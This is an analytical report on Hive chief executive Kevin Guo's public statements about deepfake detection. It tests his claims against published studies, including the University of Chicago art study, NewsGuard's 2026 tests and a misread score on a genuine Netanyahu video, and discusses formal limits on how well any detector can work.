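# Kevin Guo's public statements on deepfakes, detection and AI risk

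## Kevin Guo, Hive and the record of his statements

Kevin Guo is the co-founder and chief executive of Hive, a San Francisco company that sells software for moderating online content and detecting AI-generated media. Since about 2023 he has talked in interviews, press releases and presentations about deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered media that show real people saying or doing things they did not. He has made claims about how well software can detect deepfakes and how long it will be able to, and has called for labels and new laws. Large social platforms and the US defense department buy from Hive, so his views reach people who decide how to respond to deepfakes.

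### From a consumer app to Hive

Guo earned a BA in biology, a BS in mathematical and computational sciences and a master's in computer science at Stanford University. The Org, a website of company organisation charts, also lists two early jobs as a research assistant at medical schools, one of them studying ways to get new genes into cells for gene therapy. He then worked at Mithril Capital Management, a venture capital firm.

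Hive grew out of Kiwi, a mobile question-and-answer social app that Guo started at Stanford with Dmitriy Karpman, who earned a doctorate in computer science there and is now Hive's chief technology officer. According to *Hive* (Wang, 2023), a company profile for the investment firm Contrary, Kiwi began as a class project and grew to over 100 million users. The Org gives the same figure for registered users, a measure that tends to overstate an app's audience. Guo mentions only "millions of users" in a filmed interview on Dailymotion.

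Some of those users misbehaved. Guo says in the interview that the company tried other firms' models for catching bad content, found none of them very good, and built its own. Friends who ran other start-ups heard about the models and asked to buy access, and selling it became "almost a side hustle". By 2017 or 2018 he had concluded that the app would not last as a business. He shut it down and turned what remained of the company into Hive in early 2018. (Wang and The Org both put the change at the end of 2017, a difference of a few weeks at most.)

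At that time Hive bought and ran its own hardware instead of renting computing power from a public cloud, as start-ups usually do, and that decision still shapes the company. Guo, who played chess seriously as a boy, describes it as thinking several moves ahead. He wanted to compete with Amazon and Google in the long run, and he reasoned that a company renting its machines from them would always have the more expensive product. He says his investors "weren't that pleased with it".

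### What Hive sells

Most of Hive's products are APIs, which let a customer's software send in a file and get a result back. The best known are its moderation models, which look for content such as nudity, violence and hate speech. The customer decides what to do about it. Other models estimate whether a person in a picture is a minor, or identify the logos of about 10,000 brands, which helps marketplaces catch counterfeits. Hive also has search tools for finding duplicate images or copyrighted material.

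Hive added detection of AI-generated media in 2022 and has since split it into several products. Guo's slides for California's Fair Political Practices Commission, *The AI “Antivirus” for Generated Content* (2025), list separate detectors for AI-generated images and video, audio, music and text, and another for deepfake images and video. In November 2025 Hive also released a free version for the public, which it announced in *Introducing New Free X Bot To Analyze and Detect AI-Generated Content* (2025). Anyone on the social network X can tag the bot under a post and ask whether the picture, video or sound in the post is real.

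Hive also sells generators, AI models that produce images, video, audio or text. By mid-2023, Wang reports, Hive was selling ones that made images, video and text from a written prompt. Its moderation customers include Midjourney and Runway, which also make generators, according to Biometric Update's *DoD awards contract for deepfake detection to Hive*.

Hive's customers are mostly businesses that handle large amounts of other people's content. Guo names Reddit, Snap and Spotify, and says that hundreds of companies send Hive billions of items a month. Insurers had recently become customers when he gave the interview, after finding AI-generated damage in photographs submitted with claims. Investors valued the company at $2 billion in April 2021, when it had raised about $120 million in total and Guo said he aimed to take it public.

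This gives Guo a financial interest in the subject. Hive earns more when platforms, insurers and governments worry about AI-generated media and believe that software can catch it, and his public statements encourage both. He may be right that the worry is justified and that the software works, but both claims need evidence beyond his position at Hive.

### How a detector works

A detector here is a model trained to estimate, from the content alone, how likely an item is to be AI-generated. The method is standard in machine learning, and Hive has explained its own detectors in blog posts, including two launch notices from 2022 and *Clear Winner* (2024).

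Hive first collects examples of both AI-generated and human-made content. For its image detector, it gathered millions of images, some from generators such as DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion and others made by people, including photographs, digital and traditional art, and memes. Each is labeled with its true origin. During training, the model predicts an image's origin, and a program compares the prediction with the label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the next prediction on a similar image is closer. After many rounds, the model has learned regularities that distinguish the two groups. Nobody has to write these as rules, and many are invisible to the eye. The hope is that the same regularities appear in images outside the training set. Whether they do, and for how long after a new generator appears, is an empirical question, and much of what Guo says depends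 on the answer.

When a customer submits an image, Hive's model returns two sets of scores, each adding up to 1. The first set has one score for AI-generated and one for not AI-generated. In the example Hive published in 2022, a realistic Midjourney picture scored 0.968 for AI-generated. The second set has a score for each generator the model knows, and the highest score marks the most likely source. These scores are meaningful only if the first set indicates that the image is AI-generated, and the model cannot identify a generator it doesn't know.

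The customer picks a threshold, and its software treats anything that scores at or above it as AI-generated. The software would flag the Midjourney picture, which scored 0.968, at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.98. The score can safely be read as a 96.8% chance that the picture is fake only if someone has checked that, among items with about that score, about that share really are fake.

### Face swaps and wholly generated media

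Hive treats face swaps as a separate problem, which makes sense because a detector that judges the picture as a whole may find little wrong with a swapped video. The room, the body and the background may all come from a real camera, with only the face generated.

The face-level model that Hive launched in November 2022 splits a video into frames, detects the faces in each one, and classifies each face separately as a deepfake or not. For each face, it returns a score between 0 and 1 and the face's position in the frame. Hive adapted the model from an earlier one that estimated demographic attributes from faces, and trained it on real and synthetic video, much of it from genres where deepfakes are common, such as pornography, celebrity interviews and film clips.

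A model of this kind cannot assess an invented photograph of a burning building, which contains no face to classify. The photograph is AI-generated content (media made wholly or largely by a generator), but it is not a deepfake because it shows no real person. A face swap in genuine footage is a deepfake, even though most of the footage is real. A video of a politician made entirely by a generator is both, and either type of detector might catch it. Hive defines a deepfake more narrowly than this report does, typically as a video in which one person's likeness replaces another's. Because the categories differ, a figure for one of Hive's products does not apply to the other.

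### Watermarks and provenance

Two other methods, watermarking and provenance, often come up in the same conversations, and neither involves guessing from how a file looks or sounds. A watermark is a signal that a generator embeds in its output so that the output can be recognised later. It works only if the generator's maker chose to include it and it survives later changes to the file. Provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it was edited. The record travels with the file, usually under a cryptographic signature that exposes tampering. It can authenticate a real photograph as well as identify a synthetic one, but only if cameras, editing programs and websites write the record and keep it attached.

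A detector does not need the cooperation of the people who made a file, which is its great advantage when they are trying to deceive. But it returns only an estimate, which will sometimes be wrong.

### Two kinds of error

Two numbers describe how often a detector goes wrong at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of AI-generated items that it catches:

detection rate = AI-generated items flagged ÷ all AI-generated items

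The false positive rate is the share of real items that it wrongly calls AI-generated:

false positive rate = real items flagged ÷ all real items

Raising the threshold can only lower the detection rate and the false positive rate or leave them unchanged. A stricter setting wrongly flags fewer genuine photos but misses more fakes. A seller who quotes only one of the rates has said very little, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

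Even both numbers together do not settle how far to trust a flag, since that also depends on how common AI-generated items are in the first place. Suppose a platform receives a million images, of which 1% are AI-generated, and runs a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. (The figures are invented for the illustration.) It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 AI-generated images. It also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 real ones. Slightly more than half of the flagged images are real. If half of the million had been AI-generated, the same detector would have been right about 99% of its flags. In general, if *p* is the share of items that are AI-generated, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

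*pD* ÷ (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

and when *p* is small, the false positive rate matters enormously.

The harm a detection error does depends on the setting. A platform that sends flagged pictures to a human reviewer can accept false alarms that would be unacceptable in a school. When Hive launched a detector for AI-written text in February 2023, it told teachers to use it for screening within a broader investigation of cheating and not to treat its result as final.

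### The statements, by date

Guo's main public statements on these subjects are the following.

- **Probably November 2023.** A filmed interview with the reporter Alex York at Founders Forum in New York, a gathering of entrepreneurs and investors. York's closing questions ask for advice to founders under 30.
- **24 October 2024.** An interview with the journalist Gina Chon at Semafor's World Economy Summit in Washington, published as Semafor's *AI deepfakes should be a top concern for global intelligence agencies* (2024).
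- **5 December 2024.** A statement in a press release from Hive about its contract with the Defense Innovation Unit, the US defense department's office for adopting commercial technology.
- **December 2024.** Remarks to *MIT Technology Review*, a magazine for general readers interested in technology, about how the detector works. Biometric Update repeated some of them for the identity-technology trade.
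- **23 January 2025.** A press statement on generative AI and child sexual abuse material, issued by Hive and by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to get such material off the internet.
- **March 2025.** A keynote on "The Next Frontier of Content Moderation", which Hive announced for the Trust & Safety Summit in London on 25 and 26 March. The audience was to be people who run safety teams at online platforms, and Hive was the lead sponsor.
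- **April 2025.** The slides for California's Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that oversees campaign finance and political ethics.
- **9 April 2025.** A statement in a public letter endorsing the NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress on unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and likenesses.
- **September 2025.** Further remarks to *MIT Technology Review*.

The first date and its publisher are inferences, since the video gives neither. The description of another interview from the same series calls York a Forbes reporter at Founders Forum North America, and York addresses Guo as an "under 30 alum", presumably of the magazine's annual list. Founders Forum Group's *FF North America 2023* (2023), the organisers' summary, appeared on 23 November and places the event after President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October. Guo's remark that Hive had been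 going for five and a half years since early 2018 roughly fits those dates.

The record consists mostly of short quotations. The York interview, at fifteen and a half minutes, is the fullest statement with a transcript, but the transcript is rough. It has "constant moderation" for "content moderation" and "say with a Fusion" for Stable Diffusion, the image generator. The slides have headings and pictures but almost no complete arguments. None of the items listed is a signed article in which Guo explains his reasons at length, so a claim that sounds absolute in a quotation may have been qualified in conversation. The latest item is from September 2025 and predates the generators of 2026.

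## Guo's claims about detection accuracy and what tests found

Guo has made four main claims about how well Hive's detector works. In 2023 he told Alex York that Hive had "the only production grade model" for recognising AI-generated images and video and identifying the generator used. He told *MIT Technology Review* in 2024 and 2025 that every generated image carries a pattern that a detector can find, and that the pattern generalises to kinds of image that the detector wasn't trained on. His April 2025 slides for California's campaign-finance regulator quote an independent study as calling Hive the "clear winner".

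The claim that every generated image contains a pattern is the hardest to test, because a detector can miss a pattern that is there, and even a million detections would not prove that the next image has one. Outsiders can measure the detection rate across many generators. They can also measure the false positive rate, which matters because a pattern that also appears in real photographs is of little use. The claim also needs a date, since Guo has predicted that detection will eventually fail.

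Generalisation is easier to test. A researcher can leave one subject or generator out of the training data, then test the detector on it. Only Hive knows exactly what its detector was trained on, so outsiders have to use new generators and unusual subjects. Judging whether Hive had the only production-grade model requires a definition of "production grade" and a comparison with other products on sale in 2023. Whether the "clear winner" claim holds depends on what the study measured.

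### The University of Chicago study

The quotation comes from *Organic or Diffused*, in which Ha, Passananti and colleagues at the University of Chicago (2024) compared how well software and people distinguish human art from AI-generated images. They collected 40 works in each of seven styles (anime, cartoon, fantasy, oil and acrylic, photography, sketch, and watercolour), for a total of 280 works by 53 artists. To make matching AI images, they ran a captioning program on some of the human works and gave the captions as prompts to five generators: DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, Adobe Firefly, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and versions of SDXL from the website Civitai that users had tuned to particular styles. Each generator made ten images per style, giving 350 in all.

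The team ran the images through three commercial detectors (Hive, Optic and Illuminarty) and two research tools, DIRE and DE-FAKE. It treated scores below 40% as human art and scores above 60% as AI-generated, and left out anything in between. It also recruited 177 crowdworkers (almost none of them artists), 3,803 professional artists who volunteered through social media, and 13 expert artists experienced in spotting AI images. Each person judged 20 images.

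| Judge | AI images called human | Human art called AI-generated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 3.17% | 0.00% | 98.03% |
| Optic | 1.15% | 24.47% | 90.67% |
| Expert artists | 14.63% | 20.78% | 83.00% |
| Professional artists | 25.37% | 23.53% | 75.32% |
| Illuminarty | 4.69% | 67.40% | 72.65% |
| Crowdworkers | 40.75% | 40.81% | 59.23% |
| DIRE (most accurate version) | 0.86% | 99.29% | 55.40% |
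| DE-FAKE | 56.00% | 41.79% | 50.32% |

The experts raised false alarms because they looked for inconsistencies, such as a window latch with a slightly misplaced shadow, and some of these were ordinary mistakes by less experienced human artists.

Hive reports its three figures exactly as the paper gives them, but they do not quite fit the stated sample. The paper's breakdown by generator implies that Hive missed 11 AI images: six from Firefly, four from Midjourney and one from DALL-E 3. Three more Firefly images fell in the uncertain band. Excluding those three leaves 347 AI images, and 11 ÷ 347 gives the published 3.17%. But if Hive had also classified all 280 human works correctly, its accuracy would be 616 ÷ 627, or 98.25%. The published 98.03% requires 210 human works (546 ÷ 557). The team most likely left out 70 works that it had enlarged with an AI tool and analysed separately.

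This barely changes the accuracy, but it does affect how much can be concluded from the absence of false positives. With no errors in 210 works, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.4% at 95% confidence. Hive's summary, "It never misclassifies human art", is true of the sample but hasn't been proven for other works.

### What "clear winner" covers

In a passage about unaltered images, Ha and colleagues wrote that Hive was the clear winner "among all five detectors". Guo shortened this to "Hive is the clear winner" and added that Hive's model had outperformed human experts, which is correct for the same images. The study was largely independent of Hive. The US National Science Foundation supported the research, and the researchers used a paid Hive account so that Hive's terms would not let the company train on the artists' work.

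Guo's slide puts the quotation under a heading about detecting "the misuse of AI and Deepfakes", but the researchers say in a footnote that they were not trying to tell deepfakes from real photographs. They included photography as an art form, and it made up one style in seven. They tested no video, audio or face swaps. The result is good evidence that in early 2024 Hive could tell human art from the output of five popular generators, but it provides very little evidence about whether Hive could recognise a faked recording of a politician, the kind of case a campaign-finance regulator would worry about. A federal agency has since used the same study to justify a contract with Hive.

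The paper is also old by the standards of the field. All five generators have had successors, and Hive has changed its detector, which could identify nine generators during the paper's first tests and 27 by April 2024.

The study is also relevant to the "production grade" claim, because Optic and Illuminarty were already running commercial detectors when the team began its tests. Hive was not the only company to name an image's source, since Optic could attribute an image to one of four generators. In August 2023, a few months before the York interview, Tech Brew (2023) reported that another start-up, DeepMedia, had opened a public platform for detecting synthetic audio, video, text and images. DeepMedia was also working on a $1.25 million contract to build its tools into US defense department applications.

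Guo could defend a narrow reading of his claim. He was talking about a model that handles both images and video and identifies the generator, and he may not have considered a product like Optic's, which wrongly flagged about a quarter of the human art, ready for production. He did not define the term. Most listeners would take the claim to mean that customers had no alternative, and in that sense it was wrong. It is more plausible that Hive had the best product of its kind, at least for still images of art.

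### Images unlike the training data

The weakest detectors in the Chicago study provide the clearest test of generalisation. The team trained DE-FAKE on SDXL images made from the captions of ordinary photographs. It was 92.44% accurate on more images of that sort, but only 50.3% accurate, no better than chance, on SDXL images made from the art prompts. Only the subject matter had changed, not the generator, so DE-FAKE had not learned a pattern common to SDXL images in general.

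Hive did much better. It detected every SDXL and Civitai image that it gave a verdict on, and 91.04% of those from Firefly, the newest of the major generators. Ha and colleagues speculate that Hive had fewer Firefly images to train on. The study cannot show whether Hive's detector generalised rather well from very few Firefly images or had already been trained on enough of them to reach 91%.

A detector can work almost perfectly on one unfamiliar generator and rather badly on another. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compared academic detectors across 33 generators. B-Free was 98.9% accurate on images from the old Stable Diffusion 1.3 but 72.1% accurate on images from OpenAI's recent GPT-Image-2. FOX was 99.8% and 76.3% accurate on the same two generators, neither of which was in its training data. Hive has far more data than these projects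 and may do better, but the same problem would explain why it keeps adding generators to its training data.

In *MIT Technology Review*, Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who works on deepfake detection, described Hive's tools as state of the art. He is less optimistic about detectors in general. In CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025), an article for journalists who verify pictures, he says that detectors "become out of date if they haven't seen new data types" in training. The article contrasts his view with a line from Hive's website: "They said it couldn't be solved. We solved it." If Lyu is right, Guo's claim holds for some new kinds of image and fails for others, and only testing each kind can show which.

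### Altered images

People who want to deceive can also alter an image after generating it. To test the effect, the Chicago team altered its 350 AI images in several ways and ran them through the detectors again. Hive had detected 96.83% of the originals. Its detection rate fell to 91.88% after ordinary file compression and to between 88% and 93% after two other kinds of alteration. It fell much further, to 67.56%, when the team applied the high setting of Glaze, a program that artists use to protect their style from imitation by generators.

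In a smaller comparison on images treated with Glaze, the expert artists missed 8.97% of the AI images, while Hive missed 20.62%. But the experts mislabeled 23.53% of human works as AI, compared with Hive's 4.04%, so Hive was still slightly more accurate overall. The best result on these images, 92.54% accuracy, came when the team paired Hive with one expert and used whichever judgment was more confident. On unaltered images, the pair was less accurate than Hive alone, mostly because the expert added false alarms.

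Hive replied in September 2024 that Glaze is meant for human art and that few AI images treated with it exist to train on, so the result "has little bearing on" the model's "overall quality". It added that the model had "vastly improved" since the study came out in February.

The part of the reply about improvement has some independent support. After the paper's acceptance, Ha and colleagues tested Hive on a further kind of alteration in April 2024 and again in June, and found Hive harder to fool in June. The rest of the reply is weaker. Few people put AI images through Glaze, but those who alter an image to get it past a detector are the people platforms pay Hive to catch. A low score on these rare images may hardly affect the average but still matter a good deal to a customer facing fraud.

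Ben Zhao, one of the study's authors, told *MIT Technology Review* that he considers Hive better than most of the alternatives his team tried, but that people can circumvent it.

Detectors are still generally less accurate on altered images. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors, reports the probability that a detector gives a random AI image a higher score than a random real one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Detectors used as released averaged 0.72 on clean images and 0.54 on distorted ones. Detectors tuned on the dataset itself fell from 0.87 to 0.65.

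### Tests of Hive in 2026

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested Hive on news photographs, which are closer than art to what Guo talks about. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) selected 15 authentic images of the US-Iran war from outlets such as Reuters and the Associated Press, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok to edit each one twice. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background. The heavy edit changed the meaning, for instance by showing an intact ship sinking. They then ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of five detectors and counted a score of 50% or more as a verdict that the image was AI-generated.

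| Detector | Real photos flagged (of 15) | Light edits flagged (of 15) | Heavy edits flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |

Hive's detection rate for heavy edits is uncertain because the figures in NewsGuard's article are inconsistent. NewsGuard reports that Hive recognised nine of the 15 images, a rate of 73.33%, but nine of 15 is 60%, and 73.33% is 11 of 15. Nothing else in the article settles which is right, but Hive comes fourth of the five either way.

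Hive's results resemble those from the Chicago study. It rarely flags a real image, but as a result it misses more of the manipulated ones. AI or Not, the service that Optic ran in the Chicago study, was the one that produced the false positives there. In NewsGuard's test it wrongly flagged one real photograph and caught every heavy edit, so the 2024 ranking is a poor guide to 2026. It also flagged 13 of the 15 light edits, compared with Hive's four. Whether those count as mistakes depends on what the user wants to know, because an AI tool did change the pictures but the events in them were real.

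NewsGuard did not test any images that a generator had made from scratch, which is what Hive's main image detector is for. Customers can also set a threshold other than 50%. And the sample is very small. If a detector wrongly flags a share *F* of real photographs, the chance that it gets through 15 without an error is (1 − *F*)¹⁵. That chance falls to 5% when *F* is about 18%:

0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05

A perfect score on 15 photographs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detector that wrongly flags almost one real photograph in five. The Chicago result makes a rate that high unlikely for Hive, but that test used art and an earlier version of the detector.

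A larger test had similar results. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) covers images from posts on X, including 200 made with GPT-Image-2. A detector code-named M-H, probably Hive, produced no false positives in one part of the test and still caught a large share of the AI images. The researchers warn that this does not mean its true false positive rate is zero. Another detector, M-C, also had no false positives in that part but wrongly flagged a real image elsewhere in the dataset.

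### A score of 96.9% for a real video

In March 2026, during the war, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead and that his government was using AI-generated videos to hide it. On 15 March he posted a video of himself ordering coffee at a café near Jerusalem and showing that he had five fingers on each hand. X users ran the clip through Hive, which gave it a score of 96.9% for AI-generated, and posted the result as proof that the video was fake. Blachez and colleagues found people citing the result as evidence that he had been killed.

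The video was almost certainly genuine. The human rights organisation WITNESS sent it to three independent teams of experts, who found no significant evidence of AI manipulation and judged it very likely authentic (Chowdhury, 2026, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*). Tuquero (2026, *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*) matched the beams and shelves in the video to September 2025 footage of the same café. GetReal Security, a detection company that competes with Hive, found no sign of AI in the picture or the sound. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results when they analysed Netanyahu's videos, so Hive's was not the only software to have difficulty.

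Nobody outside Hive knows why the score was so high, and Hive did not answer NewsGuard's questions. NewsGuard suspects the cause was a filter or a light edit that blurred the background. The experts WITNESS consulted thought the blur came from a phone's portrait mode, which softens everything behind the subject. If either is right, the detector mistook ordinary processing for AI generation. That is a problem for Guo's claim about patterns, because even if every generated image carries one, a detector can still pick up something similar in real footage.

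Some users also misunderstood the score. One widely shared post, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *'They Say I'm What?'*, said the video was "96.9% created with AI", as if the score measured how much of the footage was synthetic rather than how likely it was to be fake. In 2022, Hive had demonstrated its detector on a realistic Midjourney picture that scored 0.968, almost the same as the genuine video.

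Hive did not start the rumour or spread it alone. Grok, the chatbot built into X, also called the video fake, as it had with an earlier video of Netanyahu. But a precise figure from a specialist company looks like stronger evidence than a chatbot's answer, and anyone can easily run such a check with Hive's free bot on X.

One bad result is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows how much a rare error can matter when millions of people want an answer about the same clip. Rare errors also add up on platforms, where most images are real. If 1% of 10,000 images are AI-generated, a detector that catches 97% of the AI images and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones raises 97 true alarms and 99 false ones. The Chicago figures are compatible with such a detector, since Hive caught about 97% of the unaltered AI images and its record on human art does not rule out a 1% false positive rate.

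Tal Hagin, an analyst who investigates AI-generated media, told Chowdhury that he holds each claim to "a proportional standard of evidence". He would want much more proof that a video is AI-generated if it appeared on an official government account than if it were a random clip on TikTok.

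## Whether detection can keep pace with generators, and what labels and provenance add

Guo thinks detectors can stay close behind generators for now, provided that companies like Hive keep updating them. He expects detection to fail after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that reasons as well as humans do.

### The "antivirus"

Guo said in support of the NO FAKES Act that generation and detection technologies "must evolve in parallel" (Hive, 2025). In his slides from the same month, he calls Hive's detectors an "antivirus" for AI content, a label Hive still used on a product page in 2026.

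Hive's image detector works a little like traditional antivirus software, which checks files for patterns from known malicious programs, uses some general rules to catch others, and receives updates as new programs appear. One version of Hive's product page lists 24 named sources to which the model can attribute an image, plus "Other". The model can still flag an image whose source it doesn't know. But according to the model card, NVIDIA's *ai-generated-image-detection*, Hive optimised the model for the output of popular generators such as DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Someone who uses an obscure or privately modified generator presumably has a better chance of evading detection.

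The analogy holds for updates. Hive's unsigned blog post *Why Watermarks Are No Longer The Sole Trusted Source* (2026) claims that the company's models recognise content from unfamiliar generators before training on them, but also says that detection needs "regular training as new generators appear". Both can be true if the detector works on a new generator from the start and improves after an update, which would fit its lower detection rate on Firefly in the Chicago study.

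"In parallel" is a little generous, though, because Hive can't train on a generator's output until it has some. Its update therefore comes after the release unless the generator's maker supplies samples in advance. Guo has not said how long Hive usually takes. The delay matters more for deepfakes than for computer viruses. A scanner updated on Thursday can still remove a program that arrived on Monday, but by Thursday a fake video of a candidate may have reached most of its intended audience. The Quebec AI institute Mila, which built a dataset for training newer detectors, says in *Unmasking deepfakes with AI* that modern image generators have surpassed most deepfake detectors.

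Forgers can also test a fake before they publish it, as malware writers do with viruses. Hive offers a free browser extension that gives instant results without a login. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that an attacker who paraphrased AI-written text and could query a detector five times fooled most of the detectors the paper tested. The experiment used text and older models, but an image forger can also change a file, check the score and try again.

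### The argument from AGI

Guo gave his long-term forecast to Semafor in October 2024. The argument runs as follows:

1. AGI models will have "the full range of human creativity".
2. They will therefore be able to create new content that nobody can identify as AI-generated.
3. So detection will become nearly impossible once AGI is available to the public.

He called this "unfortunate" and thought it unlikely in the immediate future. About a year earlier, in the York interview on Dailymotion, he had said that general intelligence was coming but that the world would change "fairly gradually" before it arrived. If so, detection should also get worse gradually, and no single release may make it stop working.

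The argument's weak point is the inference that creativity will make content impossible to identify. Creativity affects what a picture shows, but a detector can also use statistical traces of how software produced the pixels, which may have nothing to do with the idea behind the picture. In the Chicago study, Hive caught almost all of the AI images even though their ideas came from human artists' work.

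Hive's explanation of these traces makes the argument harder to defend. In its post on watermarks, Hive says that every generator has a specific architecture and that generating an image leaves patterns behind. An AGI would also have to produce its images by some process, and greater creativity would not obviously remove the patterns. Biometric Update reports a narrower claim from Guo, that every image from "one of these generators" has a pattern. He can consistently believe that future generators will leave none, but he needs a reason other than creativity.

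Experiments on images give his view some support. In *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an image they had to remove before a classifier could no longer tell real from generated. They blurred, shrank or cropped both kinds in the same way and trained new classifiers on each version. With heavily blurred handwritten digits, the best classifier was still right 80% of the time. With faces, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, only after they shrank the pictures from 256 × 256 pixels to 4 × 4.

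The differences between real and generated images therefore extend well beyond fine pixel noise, at least for the mostly older generators in the study. A more intelligent model might make fewer large-scale mistakes, such as badly arranged faces, but that is no reason to expect the low-level traces to disappear too. The test was also easier for the classifiers than real use would be, because each was trained on images from the same generator it was tested on.

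A generator can also escape detection without human creativity. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, trained a small diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into an image step by step) on each of 19 sets of images. Their classifiers did poorly on the simplest sets because the generator had learned to copy them almost perfectly. The digits in the study by Rafi and colleagues are also simple, but they came from a much older type of generator, which may explain why classifiers detected them so easily.

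Generators' output has been getting closer to real media without AGI. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) compares diffusion models with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type that learns by trying to fool a second network. On standard measures of distance from real data, diffusion output was 39.5% closer than GAN output for images and 18.6% closer for video. But these measures compare broad features and can miss traces that a detector uses.

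Guo's argument would be stronger if it didn't depend on creativity. A sufficiently capable AI could study detectors, work out which traces they rely on and build a generator that avoids them. That seems quite plausible for an AI that reasons as well as a good engineer. His original argument also works better for text than for images or video, because a text detector can examine only the writer's choices, and a model whose writing was as varied as human writing would leave fewer clues.

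### The formal limit

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on how well any detector can distinguish two sources of text, such as human writers and a language model. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the sources. Each source has some probability of producing a text in a given set, and TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities for any set. It is 0 if the sources are statistically identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

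The items that a detector flags are one such set, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by no more than TV:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

If the total variation distance between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. For it to catch 90% at the same false positive rate, the distance must be at least 0.89.

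The main theorem concerns the ranking score that *REALIS* reported, known as AUROC. It is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Drawing the highest curve that the inequality allows and working out the area beneath it gives

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.2 the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would score.

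The paper is about text, but the proof holds for any two sources, including cameras and image generators. The inequality also means that a good detector is evidence that the sources are far apart. In the Chicago study, Hive had a detection rate of about 97% and a false positive rate very probably below 1.4%. Those results imply a total variation distance of roughly 0.95 or more between human art and AI images, so in early 2024 the limit was far from restricting Hive on that kind of material.

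Aczel and colleagues prove that if a generator matches the distribution of real images exactly, no detector can do better than always guessing the more common class. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies the AUROC bound to images too, but concludes that generated images can always be distinguished from real ones. That can't be true for an exact match, although generators may never achieve one.

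The limit matters only if generators get close enough to human writing, which is an empirical question. Sadasivan and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, produced text closer to human web text than smaller ones did. They could estimate the distance only by reducing the model's vocabulary to five groups, which discards most of what makes writing recognisable. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) treats matching human text as the goal of training language models and calls detection "a transient phenomenon".

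In August 2025, more than two years after Sadasivan and colleagues published their theorem, the best text detector was still doing very well. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on writing of different lengths and topics from several AI models. One of them, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. It remained mostly accurate on passages of under 50 words, and it also remained accurate on AI text that other tools had rewritten to sound human. The other three detectors were less consistent in those harder cases.

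Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but point out that it applies to one sample at a time. Someone investigating a suspected bot can collect hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent and come from the same source, the TV between collections of human and machine posts approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of samples needed is proportional to 1/TV², so halving the single-sample TV quadruples that number. In one of their experiments, the AUROC of a simple classifier rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two.

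This is a good answer for bots and spam networks, but it helps much less with the kind of case Guo warns about, a single fake that spreads quickly. If a politician's account posted a thousand real photographs and one fake, averaging over the account would hide the fake. A video has many frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly the same, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that detection takes more samples when the samples depend on one another.

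A larger image can offer more evidence. In the tests by Aczel and colleagues, classifiers became more accurate as medical images grew from 32 × 32 to 128 × 128 pixels. But *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* reports that higher resolution helped people spot deepfakes and did not help most of the automated detectors.

### A label for everything

In the York interview, Guo predicted that within ten years most of the content people consume online would be AI-generated. He said people should then at least have a label telling them whether a human or a model made what they are looking at. He thought very few companies could provide that label accurately, and that the responsibility would "fall on companies like us".

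Guo's prediction runs to about 2033, and he gave no data for it. Whether it proves right will depend on what counts as AI-generated. A photograph brightened with an AI tool is hard to classify as either human-made or AI-generated, as the light edits in NewsGuard's test showed.

If he is right, it also becomes harder to supply his label with a detector. The hypothetical detector from the first section catches 95% of AI-generated items and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. When 1% of items are AI-generated, about one in 2,000 of those it labels human is AI-generated. When 60% are, the figure is about one in 14. The "human" label, which people looking for something real will care about most, therefore becomes less trustworthy as AI content spreads.

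Guo has not directly addressed watermarks or provenance standards in his recorded statements, so his view of them can only be inferred. He has said that he wants AI-generated media to be made with permission, "clearly identified, and appropriately credited". A detector can help to identify such media, but it can't establish that anyone gave permission, and naming the likely generator doesn't credit the person whose voice or work went into it. Permission and credit would seem to need some kind of record.

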